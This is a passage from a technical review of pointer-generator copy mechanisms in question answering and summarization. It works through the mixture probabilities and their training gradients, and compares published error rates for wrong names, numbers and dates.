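| 1998 | 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.060 | 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 | 0.445 |
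| 1964 | 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.090 | 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 | 0.265 |

Generation alone would produce 1964, but the mixture produces 1998, which has the higher total probability whenever p_gen is below 0.75.

The mixture also protects against years that are not in the passage. Such a year gets no probability from copying, so its total cannot exceed p_gen. With a p_gen of 0.3, even if the generator gave 1997 a probability of 1, its total would be only 0.3, less than the 0.385 that 1998 gets from copying alone. See and colleagues showed a similar correction in a conference talk. Their plain model had written "the 2015 rio olympic games", and the pointer-generator wrote 2016.

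Now suppose that the attention weights are the other way round, with 0.55 on 1964 and 0.25 on 1998.

| Year | From generation | From copying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.060 | 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 | 0.235 |
| 1964 | 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.090 | 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 | 0.475 |

The mixture now produces 1964, which is twice as probable as 1998, up from one and a half times as probable in the generator alone. Copying can even introduce an error when the attention weights favor the wrong year. If the generator had given 1998 a probability of 0.30 and 1964 a probability of 0.20, these attention weights would still have made 1964 the answer, by 0.445 to 0.265.

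See and colleagues added up the attention on every occurrence of a word because they saw that their model often attended to several occurrences while copying it. This creates another risk, because it favours words that the passage repeats. If 1964 appeared twice with a weight of 0.3 each time and 1998 appeared once with a weight of 0.4, copying would favour 1964 even though 1998 had the highest single weight. Kadlec and colleagues, whose model adds up attention in the same way, found that its accuracy fell significantly when the correct answer was less frequent in the document than other candidates. In one failure, they thought the word "film" had probably misled the model. The correct name appeared three times, only once with "film", while the name the model chose appeared seven times, six of them with "film".

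See and colleagues and Mitra also added a component called coverage, which reduces repetition such as "urinary urinary bladder". For each source word, the model keeps a running total of the attention the word has received at earlier steps. These totals form the coverage vector, which becomes an extra input to the attention scores so that the network can avoid words it has already used. See and colleagues found that this had no visible effect by itself, so they added a penalty to the training loss, equal to the sum over source words of the smaller of the word's current attention and its coverage so far. A final training phase of about two hours with this penalty removed most of the repetition. Coverage does not address wrong facts, because it only records how much attention each word has received. For example, if neither 1964 nor 1998 has received any attention yet, both have zero coverage,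 so coverage does not affect the choice between them.

### How the model learns to copy without labels

Training examples for the pointer-generator do not label which words to copy. The human answer and the passage both contain "1998", but nobody has marked the word as copied. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes the choice between copying and generating as a latent variable, meaning one that is not observed in the data. The mixture formula therefore adds the probabilities of both. The training loss depends only on the total, so the model can get a low loss by copying the word, generating it, or doing some of each. In contrast, the hard switch is trained with labels supplied by a rule, and some later designs, such as *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism* (2021), supervise the copying again.

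Without labels, the model has to learn from the slopes of the loss, which show how a small change in each number would affect the penalty. Let V be the probability that the generator gives the correct word, and let C be the total attention on that word in the source. The probability of the correct word and the loss are then

P = p_gen × V + (1 − p_gen) × C

loss = −log P

It helps to define the copying share, r, as the fraction of this probability that comes from copying:

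r = (1 − p_gen) × C / P

In the example with good attention, r is 0.385 / 0.445, or about 0.87.

**The switch.** Let z be the number inside σ in the formula for p_gen. Three slopes determine how the loss depends on z. The slope of −log P with respect to P is −1/P, the slope of P with respect to p_gen is V − C, and the slope of σ is p_gen × (1 − p_gen). Multiplying them gives

slope for z = p_gen × (1 − p_gen) × (C − V) / P

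which simplifies to

slope for z = r − (1 − p_gen)

Training moves z in the direction opposite to its slope. If copying supplied a larger share of the correct word's probability than its current weight, the slope is positive, and training lowers p_gen so that the model copies more. This happens exactly when C is greater than V, meaning that the attention gave the correct word a higher probability than the generator did. *GEM* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the same rule for mixtures in general: the adjustment to each part's weight is that part's share of the result minus its current weight.

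Three cases with p_gen at 0.3 show the effect:

- For "1998" with good attention, r is 0.87 and the slope is about 0.17, so training shifts some weight towards copying.
- For "thiem", which the generator can't write, r is 1 and the slope is 0.3, which is a stronger push in the same direction.
- For "defeated", which the source lacks, r is 0 and the slope is −0.7, so training shifts weight strongly towards generation.

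Since p_gen depends on the context vector, the decoder state and the previous word, the model can learn to copy in some situations and generate in others. Gu and colleagues describe much the same process in CopyNet. The gradients tend to encourage copying when the correct word is in the source, and the shared softmax discourages it when the word is not. They found that either copying or generating dominated in most cases.

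**The attention.** The copying term also trains the attention scores. Raising the score of one source position increases its weight and reduces all the others, because the softmax keeps their sum at one. If the correct word appears only once in the source, the slopes that come from the copying term are

- r × (aⱼ − 1) for the position of the correct word
- r × aⱼ for every other position j

These slopes are the same as those for vocabulary words in the output layer of a plain generator, except that they are multiplied by r and apply to positions in the passage. Training raises the score of the correct position and lowers the score of every other position in proportion to its attention. The slopes for the two versions of the example are as follows.

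| Source position | Slope when 1998 has most attention | Slope when 1964 has most attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | −0.39 | −0.56 |
| 1964 | +0.22 | +0.41 |
| All other words together | +0.17 | +0.15 |

When the model points at the wrong year, training makes a larger correction, and nearly three quarters of the reduction falls on 1964. This directly trains the model to distinguish between the years in a passage. Copying can therefore reduce selection errors as well as vocabulary errors, even though the copy step itself reproduces whatever the pointer selects.

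A plain generator gets no such direct correction. Its attention affects the loss only through the context vector, and the slope for the score of position j is

aⱼ × (hⱼ − h*) · G

where G is the slope of the loss with respect to the context vector. Nothing in this formula depends on which word stands at position j. Training raises the score of any position whose hidden state helps the output layer. The word next to "1998" may do this nearly as well as "1998" itself, which could explain the attention weights that Nguyen and Chiang found to be one word off. A model that copied with those weights would write the wrong word and receive a large penalty. The pointer-generator still has the indirect path, since the context vector also feeds P_vocab and p_gen, so its attention has to serve both purposes.

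The factor r determines how strongly the copying term trains the attention. For a word like "the", which the generator can usually predict, V is large and r is often small. For a rare name or number, V is usually small, so even modest attention on the right word brings r close to 1. For an out-of-vocabulary word, r is exactly 1, whatever the value of p_gen. The pointer therefore gets its strongest training from rare names and numbers, the words a plain generator is most likely to get wrong. However, if the generator already predicts a word well, r may be close to zero, and the attention can stay on the wrong position with little penalty.

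### How exact the pointing becomes

The training signal identifies an exact position only if the correct word appears once in the source. If it appears several times, the loss depends on the total attention on all its occurrences, so training does not favour the relevant one. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, illustrate this with an article that has two sentences about President Obama, one on the economy and one on a flight to Prague. Only the second "Obama" is in the right context for the question of who flew to Prague, but a model that puts all its attention on the first also has a loss of zero.

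Merity and colleagues see adding up the attention on every occurrence of a word as an advantage, since it avoids forcing the model towards a position that may be wrong. The rule of Gulcehre and colleagues, which always marks the first occurrence, would train the model to point to the economy sentence. Adding up the attention lets the model use the right occurrence, but the model can also produce the correct answer by attending to the wrong one, and such examples teach it less about matching a name to an event. This problem may be smaller for years and scores than for the names of main characters, because a passage often mentions a year or score only once.

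In two experiments, models that could copy needed less training than plain models, which fits the idea that copying trains the attention. In English-to-French translation, Gulcehre and colleagues' model with a pointer reached a lower loss on held-out data after 200,000 updates than the plain model did after 400,000 (63.91 against 65.26). They attributed this to the pointer labels, which they said acted as "guiding hints to the attention". See and colleagues, who used no such labels, trained their pointer-generator for fewer than 230,000 iterations, compared with about 600,000 for the plain model. Neither result proves that the attention became more accurate, because copying also makes many words easier to produce, and that alone could speed up training.

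Attention can also become more focused without copying, so copying probably strengthens an existing tendency. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018) reports that ordinary blended attention often becomes sharper during training, and Vinyals and colleagues had seen attention pointing at the right answer before they built a pointer network. However, *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (2023) concludes that blending makes the final model less interpretable, so its weights may be a poorer guide to which part of the input matters.

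Focused attention can also still lead to a wrong choice. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) explains that the training loss of Kadlec and colleagues' model drives its attention to rest only on the positions of candidate answers. In an example from Kadlec and colleagues, the attention falls only on names, but the model still has to choose among them, as Mitra's model had to choose among the years.

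Kadlec and colleagues came closest to testing that choice when they compared their model with the Attentive Reader, an earlier model that is very similar but blends the words of the passage before it chooses an answer. The test used CNN news articles with each name replaced by an arbitrary label, so a model could not rely on what it had already learned about a person, and nearly every mistake was a choice of the wrong name. The Attentive Reader answered 63.0% of the questions correctly and the pointing model 69.5%, which suggests that pointing improved the selection. But a simplified version of the Attentive Reader by Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning, which also blends, reached 72.4%, so a model can become better at choosing the right name without a pointer. This second comparison does not isolate the effect of pointing because, as Kadlec and colleagues note, the simplified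 version used dropout, a training technique that their own model did not use.

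## Results in question answering

Researchers tested copy mechanisms in question answering mostly between 2017 and 2023, on models much smaller than current ones. Copying greatly raised the scores of models that learned the task from scratch. The researchers did not count wrong names, numbers and dates, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reducing those errors.

### Scores with and without copying

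Mitra used MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries with several web passages for each question. For every training question, Mitra found the passage span that best matched the human answer, and kept the example only if the span and the answer had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.7. This left 75,000 training examples. In testing, the model was given the correct passage. The development scores below come from questions held out of training, with ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100.

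| Version of Mitra's model | ROUGE-L, training | ROUGE-L, development | Perplexity, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without copying | 45 | 42 | 4.48 |
| With copying | 70 | 57.5 | 4.05 |
| With copying and coverage | 74 | 59.5 | 4.62 |

Copying added 15.5 points on the development questions, and coverage added another 2. However, the training data favours copying. Mitra kept only training passages containing a span that would score at least 70 if returned unchanged, and the version with copying also scored 70 on those examples. This filter removed questions whose answers people had phrased very differently from the passage, and copying helps least on those questions. Mitra does not say whether the development questions passed the same filter.

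The gain also combines several effects. A copied phrase has the right words in the right order, a copied name can replace an UNK token, and Mitra found that copying also reduced repetition. In a ten-word answer, correcting one wrong year adds 10 points. Even one such correction in every answer would not explain a gain of 15.5 points unless the answers were very short.

The perplexity figures also suggest that better word choice explains only part of the improvement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each word of the human answer given the correct preceding words, with lower values being better. The plain version's perplexity of 4.48 means that it typically gave the correct word a probability of about 22%. With copying this rose only to about 25%, and with coverage it fell slightly below 22%, although ROUGE-L went up. Copying and coverage may therefore have helped mainly when the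 model had to continue from its own words instead of the correct ones. The comparison is rough, though, because the plain version may have received credit for predicting UNK in place of a rare word.

Mitra reports that the average p_gen was about 0.7 and concludes that the model mostly copied. In Mitra's formula, however, p_gen is the weight on generating words from the vocabulary, so 0.7 means that the model gave more weight to generating than to copying. Either the program defined p_gen the other way round or the conclusion is wrong. An average over all words is also a poor measure of how often the model copied names and dates. If p_gen were 0.95 for seven common words and 0.1 for three names, the average would still be about 0.7, even though the model copied nearly all the names.

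Mitra's only evidence that copying corrects wrong entities is the death-penalty example. The experiment therefore supports the claim that copying made answers more like the human ones, but it hardly tests whether copying prevented substitution errors.

Bi, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating External Knowledge into Machine Reading for Generative Question Answering*, tested Mitra's model under harder conditions. They used a later version of MS MARCO and gave the model all of a question's passages joined together. It scored 45.75, compared with the 59.5 Mitra reported, although the change of dataset may explain part of the difference. Human raters gave its answers to 100 questions an average of 3.54 out of 5 for correctness.

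Bi and colleagues also built a model that takes each word from the question, the passage, the vocabulary or a database of common knowledge. It scored 47.61 without the database and the training method they had designed for choosing between sources, and 38.33 when it could use only the vocabulary. Copying therefore added about 9 points, a large gain but smaller than in Mitra's experiment.

The best evidence on names, numbers and dates comes from *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), a collection of conversations in which one person asks a series of questions about a passage and another answers them. The answers average only 2.7 words, so an answer with the wrong name loses most of its score. Reddy and colleagues compared a plain sequence-to-sequence model with a pointer-generator and reported the results by type of answer. Their F1 score combines precision and recall, as ROUGE-L does, but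 ignores word order.

| Correct answer | Plain model | Pointer-generator | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 21.9 | 43.0 | 92.2 |
| Number | 15.0 | 48.6 | 91.2 |
| Date or time | 13.7 | 50.2 | 91.5 |
| "Yes" | 69.6 | 69.9 | 95.6 |
| "No" | 60.2 | 60.3 | 95.7 |

Copying doubled the score for names and more than tripled it for numbers and dates. It made almost no difference to "yes" and "no", which the model normally has to generate. We would expect this pattern if copying helps a model reproduce specific items from the passage.

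The scores still do not show what the wrong answers were. Reddy and colleagues say that the plain model tended to give common answers whether or not they appeared in the passage. Some of these would be substitution errors, such as a common name in place of a rare one, but others may have been the wrong kind of answer.

### Finding the right place to read

Even with copying, Reddy and colleagues' model did much worse than an extractive program called DrQA. They then combined the two, using DrQA to find the relevant span and a pointer-generator to turn it into an answer without seeing the rest of the passage.

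| Correct answer | Pointer-generator alone | DrQA alone | DrQA, then pointer-generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 43.0 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Number | 48.6 | 66.3 | 71.7 |
| Date or time | 50.2 | 79.0 | 79.1 |

The pointer-generator was much better at dates when it received only a short span, which usually contains few wrong dates. This suggests that many of its remaining errors came from using the wrong part of the passage. Reddy and colleagues suggest that it performed poorly because it had to memorize the whole passage before answering. The comparison somewhat favours DrQA, because they tuned its settings but ran the pointer-generator with the default ones.

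Nishida, Saito and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Style Generative Reading Comprehension*, examined the choice of where to read on a larger scale. Their model, Masque, reads a question and ten passages from MS MARCO, and in March 2019 it led the dataset's public rankings on ROUGE-L. It extends the pointer-generator so that the model can copy from the question as well as the passages:

P(w) = λ_v × P_vocab(w) + λ_q × P_question(w) + λ_p × P_passages(w)

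The three mixture weights add up to one, and the network recomputes them for each word. P_question is the total attention on w in the question, and P_passages is the total attention on w in the passages. Copying from the question helps with full-sentence answers. For the query "population of henryetta ok", Masque wrote that the population of Henryetta, Oklahoma is 5,927, and only the number had to come from a passage.

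Masque also restricts its vocabulary for each question to 5,000 common words and the words in the question and passages. It therefore cannot generate a year that is neither among the common words nor in the text, which rules out many vocabulary errors.

To choose between passages, Masque uses a ranker that gives each one a relevance score between 0 and 1. It multiplies the attention on each word by the score of its passage, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the correct year, 1998, has 0.3 of the attention and is in a passage with a relevance of 0.9, while the wrong year, 1964, has 0.4 and is in a passage with a relevance of 0.3. The products are 0.27 and 0.12, so 1998 now has more than twice the weight of 1964. If both years are in the same passage, as in the death-penalty example, Masque multiplies both by the same score, so their relative weights don't change.

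Nishida and colleagues tested several versions of Masque on development questions with full-sentence answers.

| Version of Masque | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Full model | 69.77 |
| Without the check for unanswerable questions | 69.64 |
| Without training on a second answer style | 68.20 |
| Without the ranker | 68.05 |
| With a perfect ranker | 78.70 |

The perfect ranker used the annotators' record of which passages were relevant. It added 8.9 points, far more than any other component in the table, so choosing the right passage matters greatly. However, part of the gain may come from wording, because the annotators used those passages to write the reference answers. A model that reads only those passages is more likely to use the same words as the reference answers than one that finds the same fact in another passage.

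All of these versions can copy, as can another with an older type of network, so the experiment does not show how much copying contributed. Masque still made mistakes with numbers. When asked how long a freezer takes to cool down, it answered "4 to 5 hours" in its short style and "4 to 12 hours" in its full-sentence style, but the relevant passage gave a range of three to 24 hours for a refrigerator. Nishida and colleagues list this as a copying error, but they print only one of the ten passages, so the wrong numbers could have come from another passage or from the vocabulary.

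Li, Bi and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Semantic Drift in Generative Question Answering with Auxiliary Extraction*, tried to improve the choice within the text. They had noticed that generators often drift away from the correct answer as they write. Their model, REAG, learns to mark the rationale, the piece of the passage that best supports the answer, at the same time as it learns to write. People had not marked any rationales, so Li and colleagues used the span that shared the most words with the human answer. The encoder predicts for each word whether it belongs to that span, and training adds a penalty for mistakes:

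total loss = loss for the answer + β × loss for the rationale

The number β falls during training, so training focuses first on finding the evidence and later on writing the answer. REAG does not have to copy the rationale. Its decoder attends to the encoder's hidden states as usual, but these now contain information about which words matter.

Li and colleagues started from *PALM* (2020), a model pretrained on a large amount of general text before it learned to answer questions. In one of their examples, the passage gives a sales tax of 7.625% for the city of Modesto and 8% for California. When asked for California's rate, PALM answered 7.625%, a selection error that REAG corrected. The published version of PALM includes a pointer-generator, so copying probably failed to prevent this error. However, Li and colleagues may not have kept the pointer, because their formula for the output includes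 only the vocabulary.

Drift also included errors other than substitutions. For example, one passage stated that flu shots are not made for children under six months, but PALM answered that a child that young can get one. REAG also corrected this error.

| Version of REAG | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Full model | 70.98 |
| With β held constant | 70.45 |
| Without rationale extraction (PALM) | 69.87 |
| Without pretraining | 69.54 |

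Extraction added 1.1 points. Li and colleagues also had people check the answers to 100 questions, and the share of answers without drift rose from 81.67% to 84.33%. That difference is smaller than the standard error of each percentage, which is nearly 4 points with so few questions. The method may still have reduced selection errors, because a wrong tax rate has little effect on ROUGE-L, but neither figure establishes that it did.

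### Pointers on pretrained models

Pretraining raised scores so much that the benefit of an explicit pointer became hard to see. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, fine-tuned a pretrained model called UniLM to write answers to the CoQA questions. It had no pointer but reached an F1 score of 82.5, compared with 45.4 for Reddy and colleagues' pointer-generator and 27.5 for their plain model. An extractive version of UniLM scored 84.9, so the once large gap between writing an answer and marking one in the passage had nearly closed.

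Removing the pointer from pretraining lowered PALM's ROUGE-L score on news summaries only slightly, from 39.71 to 39.49. Its developers noted that one might leave the pointer out to make training more efficient.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Guided Copy Mechanism for Conversational Question Answering*, tested adding a pointer to T5, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model. They used CoQA and gave the model the rationale that a person had marked for each question, so it did not have to search the passage. When the answer was already in the rationale, T5 matched the reference exactly 94.4% of the time both with and without a pointer. When the answer needed rephrasing, the pointer reduced exact matches from 59.1% to 58.3%. Given the right text, the pretrained model could apparently reproduce the answer without a pointer.

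Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Copy-Augmented Generative Model for Open-Domain Question Answering*, found a larger benefit with the same size of T5. In open-domain question answering, the program receives only a question and must search a large collection of documents for relevant passages. Liu and colleagues started from Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader that pairs the question with each passage, encodes each pair separately, and then lets the decoder attend to all the passages at once. They reused its attention weights for copying and added a switch that computes p_gen from the previous word and the decoder state. The switch has only 1,537 parameters. The model read 25 passages per question.

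One question was where *A Hologram for the King* was filmed. The passage mentions Morocco, Hurghada in Egypt, and Berlin and Düsseldorf in Germany. The reader without a pointer answered "Dubai in Germany". The version with a pointer answered "Hurghada in Egypt", which matches the passage but leaves out Morocco and Germany. Dubai does not appear in the shortened passage that Liu and colleagues print, so the error looks like one of vocabulary or memory, although one of the other 24 passages may have mentioned the city.

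In a second example, the question was which team has the most trophies in La Liga, Spain's football league. The plain reader answered "33", which is the correct number of titles but doesn't answer the question. The version with a pointer gave the name of the team, Real Madrid.

Liu and colleagues measured exact match on two sets of questions. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, and TriviaQA comes from quiz websites.

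| Reader | Passages in training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 25 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder with a pointer | 25 | 51.4 | 68.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, earlier result | 100 | 49.6 | 68.8 |

On Natural Questions, adding the pointer improved results more than quadrupling the number of passages did. The gain was smaller on TriviaQA, where the model also copied less and generated more. Liu and colleagues suspect that trivia questions require more complex reasoning, which makes it harder to copy the answer directly from the text.

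The number of passages may explain why Liu and colleagues' pointer helped and Zhang and colleagues' did not. Liu and colleagues found that the two readers performed about equally with few passages, and that the pointer's advantage appeared as they added more. Twenty-five passages contain many more competing names and dates than one marked rationale. Copying trains the attention directly, which could matter more when there are more candidates, but Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

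### Answers that were not in the training data

A model can answer some test questions without reading anything, because the same question was in its training data. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined 1,000 test questions from Natural Questions and found that 32.5% had a near-duplicate in the training data with the same answer. For example, "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" is in the test set, and "who played pink in the movie the wall" is in the training set. Many other test questions were new but had an answer that also appeared in the training data. In total, 63.6% of the test answers appeared there.

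Lewis and colleagues trained a version of BART, a pretrained model, to answer questions from memory, without any passages. It correctly answered 67.6% of the test questions that repeated training questions, but only 0.8% of those whose answers were not in the training data.

Liu and colleagues used the same groups to analyse their pointer. Exact match was as follows.

| Test questions | Natural Questions, no pointer | Natural Questions, pointer | TriviaQA, no pointer | TriviaQA, pointer |
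|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | 73.5 | 75.9 | 88.4 | 89.6 |
| New question, repeated answer | 41.0 | 45.1 | 66.9 | 68.4 |
| New question, new answer | 28.8 | 38.4 | 41.5 | 43.4 |
| All | 48.5 | 51.4 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

On Natural Questions, the pointer helped most when the answer had not appeared in training, with a gain of 9.6 points. One explanation is that the plain reader tends to repeat answers from training, and that copying reduces these errors by giving probability to words in the passages regardless of how often they appeared in training.

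Another explanation is that a model may write a rare name wrongly because it has not learned the word well, even if it has no competing answer in memory. Lewis and colleagues expected countries, whole numbers and public figures to be less common among the new answers, because these often appear as answers in training, so the new answers probably include more rare names. A pointer would help with both problems. Counting how many of the plain reader's wrong answers had appeared in the training data could help distinguish the two problems, but Liu and colleagues do not report this.

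The figure of 9.6 may also be too high. The three gains on Natural Questions average about 5.5 points when weighted by the size of each group in Lewis and colleagues' analysis, but the gain on the whole test set was only 2.9. Lewis and colleagues looked for repeated questions in a sample of 1,000 of the 3,610 test questions, and the pointer may have done unusually well on that sample. On TriviaQA, the gain for new answers was only 1.9 points. The results therefore offer some support for the idea that copying reduces reliance on memory, but we can't determine from them by how much.

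### What the scores did not count

Most of these comparisons score answers by their word overlap with a human answer, and a wrong name or number barely changes that score. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *KPQA*, measured the problem on MS MARCO. They had two models answer 500 questions and asked people to rate the 1,000 answers. The correlation between ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, and the human ratings was only 0.309.

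Lee and colleagues also looked at 93 questions where people had rated one model's answer much higher than the other's. ROUGE-L was higher for the answer people preferred in 61% of these cases, compared with 50% by chance. Averages over thousands of questions are more reliable than single comparisons, but a difference of one or two points, such as the one between PALM and REAG, could easily come from wording.

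To improve the scores, Lee and colleagues trained a program to estimate how important each word is to the question, and then gave more important words more weight. The scores' correlation with human ratings rose from 0.309 to 0.698. With some numbers, the program still gave more weight to a unit such as "million" or "years" than to the figure.

Exact match works better for short answers, but it gives an incomplete answer the same zero as a wrong one. If the reference for *A Hologram for the King* is the full list of places that Liu and colleagues give, the incomplete answer "Hurghada in Egypt" and the wrong answer "Dubai in Germany" both score zero.

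## Human checks of faithfulness in summaries

The best direct counts of factual errors come from research on summarization. Several groups had people compare machine-written summaries with the source articles and mark anything the articles did not support. They checked summaries from the pointer-generator of See and colleagues, which Mitra adapted for question answering, so their results are more direct evidence of wrong names, numbers and dates than any word-overlap score.

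Most of this work used two collections of news articles. CNN/Daily Mail pairs each article with highlights of three or four sentences. XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary, and the model reads only the rest. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, found that 12% of the words in the CNN/Daily Mail highlights are missing from the article, compared with 39% for the XSum summaries. A model can therefore do well on CNN/Daily Mail by reusing the article's sentences, but on XSum it has to write its own.

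### Error rates on CNN/Daily Mail

Pagnoni and colleagues gathered existing summaries of 250 CNN/Daily Mail articles from five models and of 250 XSum articles from four. Three annotators, who first had to pass a test, judged every sentence. A summary counted as incorrect if the majority found a factual error in at least one sentence. On a sample of 20 summaries, the majority's verdicts agreed closely with an expert's (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

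The table shows how many CNN/Daily Mail summaries contained any factual error. It also gives estimated rates for three types of error, calculated by multiplying the overall rate by each type's share of the incorrect summaries. These estimates are rough because the annotators did not always agree on the type.

| Model | Has a pointer | Any error | Entity error | Circumstance error | Out-of-article error |
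|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence-to-sequence | No | 74.8% | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| Pointer-generator | Yes | 26.5% | 12% | 0% | 1% |
| Bottom-Up | Yes | 62.6% | 35% | 4% | 4% |
| BERTSum | No | 27.2% | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| BART | No | 23.8% | 6% | 2% | 4% |

About a quarter of the pointer-generator's summaries had errors, compared with about three quarters of the plain model's. Wrong entities fell by roughly two thirds, and material from outside the article almost disappeared. We would expect this if copying mainly prevents vocabulary and memory errors. The wrong entities that remain are more likely to come from the article itself.

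The figures above for the two pretrained models, BERTSum and BART, come from the paper's appendix. In the main text they are swapped, with 23% for BERTSum and 27% for BART. The percentages also fit a sample of 147 articles but not one of 250, so some articles may be missing from the analysis. With 147 articles, the margin of error for the pointer-generator is about 7 points, which is too large to rank it against the pretrained models. Its lead over the plain model is far larger than that.

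Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, counted individual errors instead of incorrect summaries. They used 150 CNN/Daily Mail articles and followed See and colleagues' design for the plain model, so their comparison comes closest to isolating the pointer's effect.

| Error | Plain model | Pointer-generator | Pointer-generator with coverage | Bottom-Up | BART |
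|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents the article | 304 | 14 | 16 | 68 | 2 |
| Adds false content | 42 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Repeats itself | 139 | 68 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Leaves out a key point | 329 | 286 | 256 | 287 | 115 |
| Includes irrelevant material | 125 | 117 | 143 | 207 | 135 |

The pointer reduced misrepresentations from about two per summary to fewer than one per ten summaries. These totals include wrong verbs and descriptions as well as wrong names and numbers. Copying had much less effect on the choice of content, and the model still left out nearly as many key points as before. Huang and colleagues write that copying leads the model to include more irrelevant material, but in their counts such errors fell slightly with copying and rose only after they added coverage.

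Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, found an even lower error rate. Nine crowdworkers judged each summary that three models generated from 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. They rated 8% of the summaries from the pointer-generator with coverage as incorrect, compared with 25% for Bottom-Up and 26% for a model that selects sentences and then rewrites them. Falke and colleagues did not test a plain model.

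The gap between 8% and 26.5% for the pointer-generator comes partly from different definitions. Pagnoni and colleagues also counted sentences too ungrammatical to understand and pronouns with nothing to refer to, which can easily appear when a model copies a sentence containing "he" without the sentence before it. Their estimated rate for wrong entities alone is about 12%. In Huang and colleagues' sample, the 14 misrepresentations affected at most 9% of the summaries. The three studies therefore suggest that about one pointer-generator summary in ten gets a participant or a similar fact wrong.

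Human checks can also miss errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four benchmarks in which annotators gave each summary a single label. The labels followed the average quality of the sentences more closely than the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, and a manual review found errors in many summaries labelled faithful. Such a label can miss one wrong year in an otherwise correct summary. The counts above are less prone to this problem because the annotators judged separate sentences or marked individual errors.

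### A copying model with many errors

Bottom-Up had more than twice as many incorrect summaries as the pointer-generator in Pagnoni and colleagues' study and about three times as many in Falke and colleagues' study, although it is also a pointer-generator. In *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018) designed it to copy shorter pieces after finding that more than half of the words an ordinary pointer-generator copied were in runs of over ten words, compared with 10% in human summaries.

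Their solution was to train a second network that estimates, for each word i of the article, the probability qᵢ that a summary would reuse it. When the pointer-generator writes a summary, the program changes its copying weights:

- if qᵢ is above a chosen threshold, the weight stays at aᵢ
- otherwise, the weight becomes 0

The program then rescales the remaining weights. The model can still generate a blocked word from its vocabulary, but it cannot copy it.

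In one successful case, the ordinary model copied a sentence about Angela Merkel's holiday that named her husband and gave his profession, while Bottom-Up kept the sentence but dropped both details. Bottom-Up also had a higher ROUGE-L score, 38.3 compared with 36.4 for See and colleagues' model with coverage.

Cutting can also connect the wrong pieces. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, an article reports that the world's oldest person was born on March 5, 1898 and died a few weeks after turning 117. Bottom-Up wrote that she "has died on March 5, 1898". The date is in the article, but as her date of birth, so this is a selection error.

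The ordinary pointer-generator makes such errors too, though less often. Falke and colleagues quote an article in which Prince George is about to become an older brother because the duchess "is due to give birth to her second child". In the pointer-generator's summary, Prince George was due to give birth.

When a model copies a long stretch of text, the journalist has already connected each name or date with the right event, but when it copies several short pieces, it has to make those connections itself. Huang and colleagues attribute Bottom-Up's errors to incomplete information, because the model can copy only words selected beforehand. However, its encoder still reads the full text, so the need to join more pieces seems a more likely cause.

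### How much of the benefit comes from copying whole sentences

Given the results for Bottom-Up, copying may help only because it makes the summary extractive. See and colleagues found that their final model copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, while human summaries did so 1.3% of the time. A much simpler program could achieve that kind of accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' test, a program that returned the first three sentences of each article made no factual errors and scored higher than the pointer-generator on ROUGE-1 (41.6 against 38.9).

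The model copied much more when it wrote summaries in testing than it had in training. Its average p_gen, the weight on generating rather than copying, rose from about 0.30 early in training to 0.53 at the end, but was only 0.17 in testing. See and colleagues think this is because the model no longer receives the human summary word by word, which interrupted any long copy during training. In testing, the model's previous words are often ones it has just copied, so the easiest way to continue is probably to copy the next word too.

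Before asking people to judge faithfulness, Durmus and colleagues removed every summary sentence that was identical to an article sentence or to a continuous part of one. They also removed sentences that made no sense, then had annotators judge 200 of the remaining sentences from each model. The faithfulness score is the average share of annotators who called a sentence faithful.

| Model | Sentences copied whole or as one continuous part | Faithfulness of the other sentences |
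|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 69.6% | 70.1% |
| Sentence selector and rewriter | 49.0% | 68.3% |
| Bottom-Up | 25.6% | 64.2% |
| BERTSum | 13.7% | 95.0% |

Without the copied sentences, the pointer-generator is only 6 points ahead of Bottom-Up. A rough calculation shows how much the copied sentences matter. If they are all faithful, the overall score is

- 69.6% + 30.4% × 0.701 ≈ 91% for the pointer-generator
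- 25.6% + 74.4% × 0.642 ≈ 73% for Bottom-Up

If Bottom-Up copied as many sentences as the pointer-generator but was no better at the rest, it would reach 89%, so copying longer stretches accounts for about nine tenths of the difference between the two models.

The difference between the pointer-generator and the plain model is harder to explain this way. The plain model misrepresented the article 304 times in Huang and colleagues' sample. If copying had removed every error from 70% of the sentences and changed nothing in the others, about 90 errors would have remained. The pointer-generator with coverage made 16. Copying seems to have improved the edited sentences too, although this calculation combines two studies and assumes that the errors were spread evenly.

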